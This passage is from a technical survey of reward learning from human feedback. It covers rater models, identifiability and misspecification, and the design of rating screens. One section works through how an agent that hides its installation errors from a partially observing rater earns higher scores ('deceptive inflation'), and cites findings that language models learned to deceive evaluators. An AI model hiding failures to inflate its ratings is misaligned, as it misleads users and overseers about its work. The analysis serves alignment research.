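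MacGlashan and colleagues' learning method, COACH, treats each signal as an estimate of the advantage and raises or lowers the probability of the action accordingly. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH settles on a stable policy when the feedback equals the advantage. TAMER, an earlier system that learned to predict a trainer's signal, assumes that the trainer's standard doesn't depend on the learner's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case in which this assumption caused TAMER to unlearn a behaviour.

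The dog experiment suggests that pooling old and new feedback is risky, because a rating of 10 given to a beginner and a rating of 10 given to an expert don't indicate equally good actions.

### Single replies and long tasks

These differences disappear when a rater compares two summaries of the same story. Both summaries start from the same situation, so V*(start) cancels, and both complete the task, so V*(end) is zero. Only r(x, y) remains, so partial return, regret and change in expected return predict the same choice. A baseline set by the current policy also cancels, as long as the rater holds both summaries to the same standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most uses of human feedback to train language models involve single-step decisions of this kind.

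The differences return when one reply affects what happens next. Suppose a user asks which laptop to buy, and one reply recommends a model immediately while the other asks about the user's budget. A rater who judges only the reply on the screen may prefer the recommendation, but one who considers the whole conversation may prefer the question because it leads to better advice. An agent that spends an hour fixing a program makes many choices like this, and most of its early steps, such as reading files, are useful mainly for what they make possible later.

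*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines how developers trained early chat systems, including ChatGPT. The training raised the score of each reply without adding the scores of later replies, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. If raters judged each reply only on its own merits, this would make the system short-sighted. But if they judged by regret, their answers already took later turns into account, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same in both cases, but the learned score means something different, and whether the system plans well depends on how far ahead the raters were looking.

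The opposite error is to add up scores over many steps when the raters have already looked ahead. This double counting could affect the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues. It does no harm if the learner has estimated the scores perfectly, because the best action in any situation has zero regret. Perfect play from then on therefore adds nothing to the total, and the best policy stays the same.

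But estimates are never perfect. If the best action scores slightly above zero at every step, the agent can increase its total indefinitely by going in circles. If the best action scores slightly below zero, the agent does better by ending the task early. Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the difference was as this reasoning predicts. The researchers reduced the error by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for each extra step, which taught the learner approximately where zero was.

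### What the rater can't see

A person who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read. The standard feedback model ignores this and assumes that the rater saw everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, replace that assumption with a rater who sees only an observation o, such as a log or a final message, and forms a belief B(τ | o) about which trajectory τ produced it. The rater scores the observation by its expected return:

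score(o) = Σ B(τ | o) × G(τ)

G(τ) is the true return of the trajectory, and the sum runs over every trajectory the rater thinks possible. The rater chooses between observations by the Boltzmann rule, using these scores as rewards. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the rater's belief provides the grounding.

Suppose an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only its log. A successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −5. The agent can suppress error messages, so that success and failure leave the same clean log. When the log is clean, the rater believes there is a 90% chance that the installation worked and gives it a score of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. The rater therefore underestimates each success by 1 and overestimates each hidden failure by 9.

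If 20% of installations fail, an agent that leaves its errors visible gets an average score of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−5) = 2.2, while an agent that hides them gets 4. Both agents have a true average return of 3, or less for the second if the user loses time finding the failure later. Standard training will therefore teach the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They define it as occurring when raters overestimate a policy's results more than those of the truly best policy and also score it higher.

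Too little trust causes a different problem. Suppose the rater believes that a clean log means success only 10% of the time, and so scores it −4. The agent could print a long log that proves the installation worked, with a penalty of 1 for the time it takes to read. The true return falls from 5 to 4, but the score rises from −4 to 4. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the rater's underestimates but gives up true return to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Overjustification can happen even with the original 90% trust. If the penalty for a long log were only 0.5, it would score 4.5, while a short clean one would score 4.

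Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever unlimited feedback of this kind leads training to the wrong policy, provided that each trajectory always produces the same observation. The reason follows from the definitions. Averaged over a policy's behaviour,

apparent return = true return + overestimates − underestimates

Suppose the trained policy has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than the best policy. Then either the overestimates have grown, which is called deceptive inflation, or the underestimates have shrunk, which is called overjustification. Direct preference optimization has the same problem because it fits a policy to the same answers.

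The paper's examples are deliberately tiny, and its experiments use simulated raters. Agents there switched between good and bad behaviour at almost exactly the levels of trust that the theory predicted. For evidence from larger systems, Lang and colleagues cite other work from 2024 in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had a partial view or too little time.

The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the current policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. A rater who knew that 20% of the clean logs hid a failure would score each of them 3, their true average. But training changes the policy, so a belief of 90% may be accurate at first and far too high once the agent has learned to hide errors.

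### Putting the rater's beliefs into the model

A designer who knows what raters believe can include those beliefs in the feedback model. The learner then treats the score of 4 as a mixture of success and failure, instead of assigning a return of 4 to a hidden failure.

But the learner can't work out the separate returns from their average. Returns of 5 for success and −5 for failure average to 4 under the rater's belief, and so do returns of 3 for success and 13 for failure. A rater who preferred failures could therefore give the same answers about clean logs as one who preferred successes. The learner needs other evidence to rule this out. A log that shows an error would help, but only if the learner can assume that visible and hidden failures are worth the same.

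Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty *ambiguity*. They show that two sets of returns are indistinguishable exactly when the rater's beliefs give them the same average for every possible observation, apart from a constant added to every return. In some tasks no ambiguity remains, because the rewards of individual steps appear in many trajectories and restrict what the returns can be. In others, a set of returns can fit every answer and still lead to a terrible policy.

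Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard training chose the wrong policy, and tested a learner that knew the rater's beliefs on them. It chose the right policy in three cases and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attributed that correct result to luck.

Real beliefs are much harder to write down than a single probability of 90%, because they differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every file and process on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features they care about, such as whether the program works. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, so a rough model may be good enough.

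Two other approaches reduce the need for such a model. A developer could combine some expensive evaluations, in which the rater sees everything, with cheap ones based on a partial view. Or raters could question the AI system about what it did, but this depends on getting truthful answers, which Lang and colleagues regarded as an unsolved problem.

### What the rater thinks the agent can do

Even a rater who sees the whole clip has to guess what the agent would do next. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The inland road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −90 if the car goes over the edge. A rater who thinks the car would go over 5% of the time values the cliff road at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 and prefers it. If the car would actually go over 20% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90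 = −10, and the rater's preference teaches the car to take the worse road.

The regret model assumes that the rater imagines perfect driving after each decision. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace perfect driving with whatever policy the rater believes the agent will follow. A clip's score is then the discounted sum of its advantages over that policy, and these scores replace rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rater imagines perfect driving, this is the regret model. If the rater expects the agent to keep driving as it does now, the advantage is the one in COACH.

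A rater's best belief is the one that leads to the best trained policy. If an agent could learn any policy and had unlimited, error-free answers, it would do best with raters who assume it will act perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues argue that when the agent is limited, raters should judge by what it will be able to do after training.

They also limit the damage from a mistaken belief. Let δ be the error in the rater's estimate of the value of one action in one situation, compared with the best belief. Then

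return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

With an error of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 5. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without slips and that the trained policy follows every answer. It also treats each situation separately, so it doesn't cover neural networks, in which learning about one situation changes behaviour in others. When there are several mistakes, Dandekar and colleagues use the largest δ. That can understate the loss if a rater overrates one action and underrates its rival in the same situation, because the comparison between them is then wrong by up to 2δ. A refined bound weights each mistake by how often the agent visits the situation where it occurs.

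To see how the theory works in practice, they simulated an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs. At each step the agent had a fixed chance of making a random move, which training could not remove. The simulated rater assumed a value for this chance, and that value was sometimes wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Random moves the rater assumed | Actual: none | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
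|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did better with a rater who assumed none. For the clumsiest agent, a correct belief improved the return by about 1.1 compared with assuming perfect play. For the perfect agent, assuming 10% random moves lowered the return by 4.4. In this grid, underrating a capable agent reduced the return more than overrating a clumsy one, so the results give only modest support for dropping the assumption of perfect play.

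Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about an agent affect real people's answers. They recruited 259 participants to compare videos from a driving simulator and analysed the answers of 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove more cautiously, for example by waiting behind a slow vehicle that the other overtook.

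People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving, but the effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other is. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers in which participants were extremely confident.

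A crash video might make people nervous about driving in general rather than change their beliefs about the car. To check, the researchers asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the replies for concern about safety. People who had seen the crash expressed more concern about the car, which suggests that their beliefs about it had changed, though it doesn't rule out general nervousness. The researchers didn't train a car on these answers, so the study doesn't show how much the change would affect the car's policy.

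They recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits and showing them recordings of its current behaviour during training. The recordings should be a fair sample, because a company that showed only the agent's successes could push raters towards the answers it wanted.

Correcting raters' beliefs may not always be necessary. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model a rater who adds the rewards in a clip to a personal, possibly wrong, estimate of the rewards still to come. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner can work out what the rater wants, whatever the rater believes about the future. In the simplest case, two clips end in the same situation, so the rater's estimate of the future is the same for both and cancels. The rater's choice then depends only on the rewards inside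 the clips.

This helps a system that first estimates the reward function and then plans using accurate knowledge of its own abilities. A policy fitted directly to the answers, like the one in the grid simulation, has no such planning step, so it learns the rater's mistaken forecasts along with what the rater wants.

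## Checking what the answers can reveal about the reward

Answers can leave the reward uncertain even when the feedback model is exactly right and the supply of answers is unlimited. Suppose raters prefer summary A to summary B 75% of the time. As before, that puts A's reward about 1.10 higher if β = 1, but only 0.55 higher if β = 2. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the predicted answers, so rewards of 11.10 and 10 fit as well as 1.10 and 0. More answers would make the 75% more precise but would not determine the size of the gap or the level of the rewards.

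A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. β times the reward difference is identifiable, but β and the rewards themselves are not. The product is enough to pick the better of two summaries. The standard training sequence also depends on the size of the rewards, because it balances them against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a wrong β doubles every reward, a reward difference that should multiply the starting model's odds by ten multiplies them by a hundred.

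The unknown constant can also differ from story to story. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that comparisons within a prompt determine the reward only up to an added constant that depends on the prompt. A reward model trained on them can rank two summaries of the same story. But if it gives 3 to a summary of one story and 2 to a summary of another, the first isn't necessarily better, and a rule such as "publish anything above 2" has no basis in the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. If raters compare poems only with poems and essays only with essays, their answers don't show how a poem ranks against an essay.

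Asking raters whether an answer meets a fixed threshold can supply information that comparisons leave out. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer has an average reward and a spread around it. Comparisons can't identify both, since doubling every average and every spread gives the same choices. The paper proves that two fixed thresholds are enough to identify both. Suppose raters say whether a summary is acceptable (a reward above 0) and whether it is excellent (above 2). If 84% call it acceptable and 16% call it excellent, the only bell curve that fits has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

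### Which changes to the reward go unnoticed

For behaviour over many steps, there are more ways to change a reward function without changing the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes each kind of feedback can detect. They treat the feedback as a function f of the reward function R, and whatever the designer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy, as a function g. The feedback is sufficient if

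f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

*Potential shaping* is a change to the reward that often goes unnoticed. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at a petrol station and 0 everywhere else. A delivery van then gains 9 on entering the station and loses 10 on leaving it one step later, which discounting reduces to 9. The gain and loss cancel, so the detour is worth the same as before.

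Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose a road is clear half the time and blocked half the time. Rewards of 2 for clear and 0 for blocked average 1, and so do rewards of 0 for clear and 2 for blocked. A driver who must decide whether to take the road before knowing its condition behaves the same way under both sets of rewards.

The table gives the main results. When several actions are equally good, the demonstrators in the first row take each of them some of the time. The Boltzmann rows assume the learner knows β.

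| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes it can't detect | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and single-step rewards in the same order | Not always |
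| Boltzmann comparisons of segments | Only changes to rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and changes to rewards for steps that never occur | Yes |

Raters who make mistakes can reveal more about the reward than raters who don't. A perfect rater always chooses a reward of 3 over a reward of 1, and always chooses 1.5 over 1, so the answers show only which reward is larger. A Boltzmann rater makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. This matters when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe road is worth 1 and a risky road has a 50% chance of a prize and a 50% chance of nothing. The risky road is better if the prize is worth 3, because it is then worth 1.5 on average, but worse if the prize is worth 1.5, because its average is then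 0.75.

But this extra information comes from the assumed shape of the errors as much as from the answers, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error wouldn't provide it. The shape is also hard to check. In the earlier check on A, B and C, the Bradley–Terry model predicted a 90% preference for A over C, and a model with normally distributed errors would predict 91%, so telling them apart would take several thousand answers. A more reliable way to learn the sizes of rewards is to ask raters to choose between gambles, such as a certain outcome and a 50% chance of a better one. If the choices are consistent, they determine the sizes up to a common scale without any assumption about errors, although they still can't reveal potential shaping.

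The result for Boltzmann comparisons of segments also depends on the segments having different lengths. If every clip shows three moves, adding 2 to the reward of each move raises every return by 6 and leaves every comparison unchanged. For a van that loses 1 point per move, this turns the loss into a gain of 1, and without discounting the best policy becomes driving around forever. Clips that run past the end of the task, like those Knox and colleagues added, would reveal the error. Raters who judge by regret would also reveal it, because driving in circles would no longer count as a mistake under the altered reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the regret model has better identifiability than partial return.

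### Moving to a new environment

The best policy in the training environment may be the wrong one elsewhere. Watching drivers on the road that is clear half the time doesn't reveal whether the reward is 2 for clear and 0 for blocked, or the reverse. If the council widens the road and it is now clear 90% of the time, taking it is worth 1.8 on average under the first pair of rewards and 0.2 under the second. A van that could take another road worth 1 would choose the widened road if it had learned the first pair, and the other road if it had learned the second.

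Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If moving reward between outcomes leaves the data unchanged, then wherever the chances of the outcomes change, the learned reward for an action can take any value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny change in the chances removes any guarantee. The same is true of the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses at the petrol station cancel. If the van then plans with γ = 0.5, it gains 9 on entering and loses only 5 on leaving, so the station becomes worth a detour.

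These are worst cases, and a learner that prefers simple reward functions may never infer a bonus for petrol stations. The theorem about outcomes also applies only when rewards depend on what happens after an action. It affects demonstrations more than comparisons of clips, because a rater who sees a clear road in one clip and a blocked road in another can say which is better. Data from several environments also reduces the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always helps when each reveals something about the reward that the other doesn't, though they found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

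### What people want and how they err

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner observes only the behaviour π, so it has to solve p(R) = π for both p and R.

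Any reward function can be part of a solution. Three solutions are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take, and plans perfectly.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action they actually take, and always does the worst thing possible.

The same answers also fit a person who has the opposite preferences and tends to choose what they don't want. In the Bradley–Terry model, a β of 1 with reward r gives the same answers as a β of −1 with reward −r. A designer who requires β to be positive is assuming that people tend to choose what they want, which is sensible but can't be confirmed from the answers.

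Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help to choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program can run any correct explanation to get the person's behaviour, then use a few more lines to define what the person wanted as exactly that behaviour. Empty explanations like this are therefore never much longer than the shortest one. An explanation that reverses both the reward and how the person acts on it needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

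A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must include details about human error. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, because nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language, and they assume a reasonable one.

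Whatever policy a learner follows, some reward function that fits the human behaviour would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that the learner has to interpret, and people's accounts of their own values change with details such as the order of the questions.

But people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and that a learner needs some of them too. One option is to start by assuming that people are roughly rational and let the learner revise that assumption. Another is to learn what errors people make on tasks where the reward is known, then assume that they make similar errors elsewhere. To learn such errors,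 Ghosal and colleagues told people which goal to pursue.

Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried both options in 2019. They learned the biases and the rewards in separate steps, but they ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. So the impossibility result doesn't rule out learning from feedback, but the designer has to supply some assumption about rationality.

### How many answers, and about what?

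Real studies have limited data. If 100 raters compare two summaries and 75 choose A, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of 0.23. Four times as many answers would halve the error. Liu, Shi and Sun show in their survey that the information an answer provides about the difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. If the 100 raters split 99 to 1 instead, each answer therefore provides far less information, and the standard error rises to about 1.0.

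Reward models have to generalise from the pairs that raters saw to pairs they didn't. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study this when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood, the method in the standard training sequence. Ignoring a small correction term, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

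typical error in the reward differences ≤ (C / κ) √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and κ is the value of p(1 − p) for the most one-sided pair the model allows. The typical error is the root mean square over the pairs that raters compared. Even when this error is small, the estimate can still be inaccurate for features that rarely differed between the options.

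In the paper's main example, that gap ruins the policy. The version below applies Zhu and colleagues' numbers to summaries. Suppose a wrong ending subtracts 1 from a summary's reward and lively prose adds 0.1. The best summary is then lively and has the right ending. The study collects 999 comparisons between a lively summary and a plain one, both with the wrong ending, and one comparison between two plain summaries, only one of which has the right ending.

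In that one comparison, the rater picks the wrong ending with probability 0.27. If this happens, maximum likelihood gives wrong endings the highest weight the model allows, and the policy chooses them. More comparisons of prose style don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

A *pessimistic* estimate avoids this failure. The learner considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, scores each policy by the worst of them, and picks the policy with the best score. This amounts to subtracting a penalty that grows with the uncertainty:

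pessimistic score = estimated reward − error bound × coverage number

The coverage number is large when a summary differs from a reference summary in ways that few comparisons tested. If the reference is the plain summary with the right ending, the lively summary with the right ending differs from it only in style, which 999 answers tested, so its coverage number is about 1. For a plain summary with the wrong ending, the number is about 32, the square root of 1,000. As n grows, the error bound shrinks, and so does the penalty on the best summary. The penalty on wrong endings stays large because the study still has only one answer about them.

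Zhu and colleagues prove that this method gets close to the best policy if the data covers that policy well, even if it covers worse policies poorly. They also show that no method can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes fixed features and a correct feedback model. For neural networks, whose features also change during training, their bound includes an error that doesn't vanish with more data. In 2023 they left open how to remove it.

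Even so, the result helps explain some common practices. The penalty for moving away from the starting model acts as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near outputs that resemble the training data. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a more direct version, which subtracts a measure of uncertainty from each reward. They also explain why accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to safety: training pushes the policy toward the answers with the highest estimated reward, and the reward model often overestimates those answers.

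The number of possible answers also matters. When raters rank several summaries, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works, but that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* proves that when comparisons have four possible answers, the fitting problem is no longer convex under any model that meets the paper's requirements. A search for the best fit can therefore get stuck at a worse one.

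### When the model of the rater is wrong

These guarantees assume that raters choose according to the model. Skalse and Abate asked which departures from the model are harmless when people give demonstrations. They assumed unlimited data and required the right result for every possible reward function.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors still finds the best policy if people take every action sometimes and the best action most often, because it assigns the highest value to the most common action, whatever the exact frequencies. Near-copies can break this condition by dividing people's choices among several versions of the best answer, as in the example from Xu and colleagues. The learner also ranks all the other policies correctly only if people follow the Boltzmann rule, though its value for β can be wrong. A learner that assumes perfect demonstrations is reliable only if people make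 no errors.

A learner with unlimited data and a free choice of reward function can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. A learner with a handful of answers can't do this reliably, and one that chooses from a short list of reward functions may not be able to do it at all. The tolerance for a wrong β is therefore consistent with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that overestimating β does real harm.

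Skalse and Abate also prove that the usual models aren't robust to a wrong discount factor γ. Suppose a person can have 1 point now or 2 points two steps later. With γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.5 points now, so the person takes the 1 point. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 multiplies the later reward by 0.81 and infers that this reward is probably less than 1.23 points, when it is 2.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same kind of error in simulations. A short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumed Boltzmann choice concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good. Across many simulated biases, assuming the wrong model did much more damage than the biases did when the learner knew about them.

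No model of people will be perfect, so designers need to know how much damage a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The discouraging one applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's in every situation but who leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. This person's behaviour differs from the model's only in very narrow ranges around the actions in the data, which hardly affects the overall match.

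Real people are unlikely to behave like this, and under an extra condition the error has a limit:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least c as the reward's parameters change. With c = 1, a mismatch of 0.01 allows a typical error of about 0.14. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, so a designer can't assume it holds.

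The bound on the mismatch can also be very loose. For people who misjudge how their actions work, it includes a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)². With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the assumed probabilities allows a mismatch of up to 8, which rules out very little.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a more accurate model of the person led to a smaller error in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the error fell steadily. But the test was easy, because the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

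Hong and colleagues' results on short-sighted people differ from Skalse and Abate's because the two groups use different assumptions and measures of error. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identifies the reward, and they show that a slightly wrong discount factor causes limited average error in the reward's parameters. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and require the right policy every time, and they show that any error in the discount factor can lead to the wrong policy. Both groups agree that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward without further conditions. Neither offers a guarantee for new environments, and Hong and colleagues note that small errors in the reward cause large losses in some environments.

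### Errors that more data won't remove

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong and Poupart (2026) prove that using a larger reward model only partly solves the problem of misspecification, even though it can represent more complicated wants. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from features too crude to tell different answers apart, and richer features reduce it. The other comes from preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce, and richer features increase it because they expose more of these conflicts.

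Three summaries can form a cycle, where two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best possible scores are then all equal, which predicts 50% for every pair and gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. Predicting the true two thirds would give 0.637. The extra 0.057 is due to the model's features if it can't tell the summaries apart, and to its having to use scores if it can. Dong and Poupart extend their results to direct preference optimization, and show that training the features and the scores together doesn't guarantee the best balance.

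Liu, Shi and Sun describe a 2025 method called DRPO, which limits the damage by combining a model of raters' preferences with a model of the policy that produced the answers. Its estimate approaches the truth if either model is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the loss depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute about 0.01. The method is most useful when developers know exactly which policy produced the answers, as they often do.

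*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that human feedback can produce useful policies, but that the learned reward is only partly identified and depends on how the method combines people's answers. That reward shouldn't be used as a measure of welfare without further assumptions.

### Checking a planned study

A designer can look for most of these problems before paying any raters.

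1. Write down what the reward is for. Ranking summaries of one story requires much less than planning a long task or working in a new environment.
2. Look for two reward functions that would lead to different decisions but give the same probability for every planned answer. Good candidates are a constant added to each step, a separate constant for each prompt, and reward moved between the outcomes of an action. If such a pair exists, add a question that separates them, because a larger sample won't.
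3. List the assumptions that no answer can test, such as a positive β, and give a reason for each.
4. Count how many comparisons vary each important feature. In the study of wrong endings, this count would have been 999 for style and 1 for accuracy.
5. Simulate raters with a known reward function, fit the reward model to their answers, and train a policy on it. Then measure the true reward of what the policy produces, as well as the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.
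6. Repeat the simulation with raters who break the model in plausible ways, for example by planning only a few steps ahead or by missing a wrong ending half the time. If the policy gets much worse, run a pilot study to find out whether real raters make that mistake.

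## Designing the question and the screen

A rater may fail to notice that summary B gets the story's ending wrong because they read carelessly, or because the screen showed only the first half of the story. If the designer puts the story's last paragraph beside the summaries, raters who put accuracy first will miss the mistake less often, so a click on B becomes stronger evidence that the rater puts style first. A learner that still assumes the old error rate will infer less from each click than it should.

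The answers a screen offers also affect the estimated rewards. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 see no difference. If the screen has an "about the same" button and the learner ignores ties, the odds are 3 to 1 for A, and the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 puts A's reward 1.10 higher than B's. With only two buttons, the 40 undecided raters must pick one. If they split evenly, the split is 65 to 35 and the estimated difference falls to 0.62. Recording each tie as half a vote for A and half for B, as Christiano and colleagues did, also gives 0.62.

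The wording of the question affects which reward function the learner estimates. Raters comparing summaries of a story must each decide how to weigh accuracy against style if the question is "Which is better?", but they judge mostly accuracy if it is "Which would you trust if you hadn't read the story?" A feedback model that is right for one screen can therefore be wrong for another, even with the same raters and summaries.

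### Clicks, ratings, rankings and text boxes

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to four ways of asking raters about summaries.

| Dimension | Pairwise click | Rating from 1 to 7 | Ranking of four | Text box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
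| Intent | Evaluate | Evaluate | Evaluate | Evaluate, instruct or describe |
| Expression | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Implicit |
| Engagement | The system asks | The system asks | The system asks | The system asks or the rater volunteers |
| Relation to other items | Relative | Absolute | Relative | Either |
| Content level | A particular summary | A particular summary | A particular summary | A summary, a general feature or the rater's own situation |
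| Actuality | Something the rater saw | Something the rater saw | Something the rater saw | Something seen or imagined |
| Time span | The whole summary | The whole summary | The whole summary | Anything from one word to the system's general behaviour |
| Number of possible answers | 2 | 7 | 24 | Practically unlimited |
| Exclusivity | Can be the only source | Can be the only source | Can be the only source | Usually supplements other feedback |

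Metz and colleagues class natural language as implicit feedback, even when someone comments deliberately, because software has to interpret it before a reward model can use it. A simple interpreter might record 1 for a positive comment, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. It would reduce "Lively, but the ending is wrong" to a single number and discard the reason.

Clicks, ratings and rankings differ in only two rows of the table, but those differences affect what a designer can learn. When one rater compares three summaries with one click per pair, the clicks can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles, while a ranking allows only the other six. A designer who collects rankings will therefore never see a cycle in one person's answers, even if that person would have produced one by clicking.

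More expressive feedback usually takes more effort. Metz and colleagues suggest more expressive feedback for open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, and consider simple buttons reasonable for tasks with a clear goal, such as putting dirty dishes in a dishwasher.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same replies from Alpaca-7B, an early language model. People scored each reply from 1 to 7. Separately, people picked the better of two replies or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons, so that a reply scored 5 beat one scored 4. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

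Most of the disagreement involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons (40.8% against 30.9%), as expected from a coarse scale, on which replies worth 5.6 and 6.4 would both get a 6.

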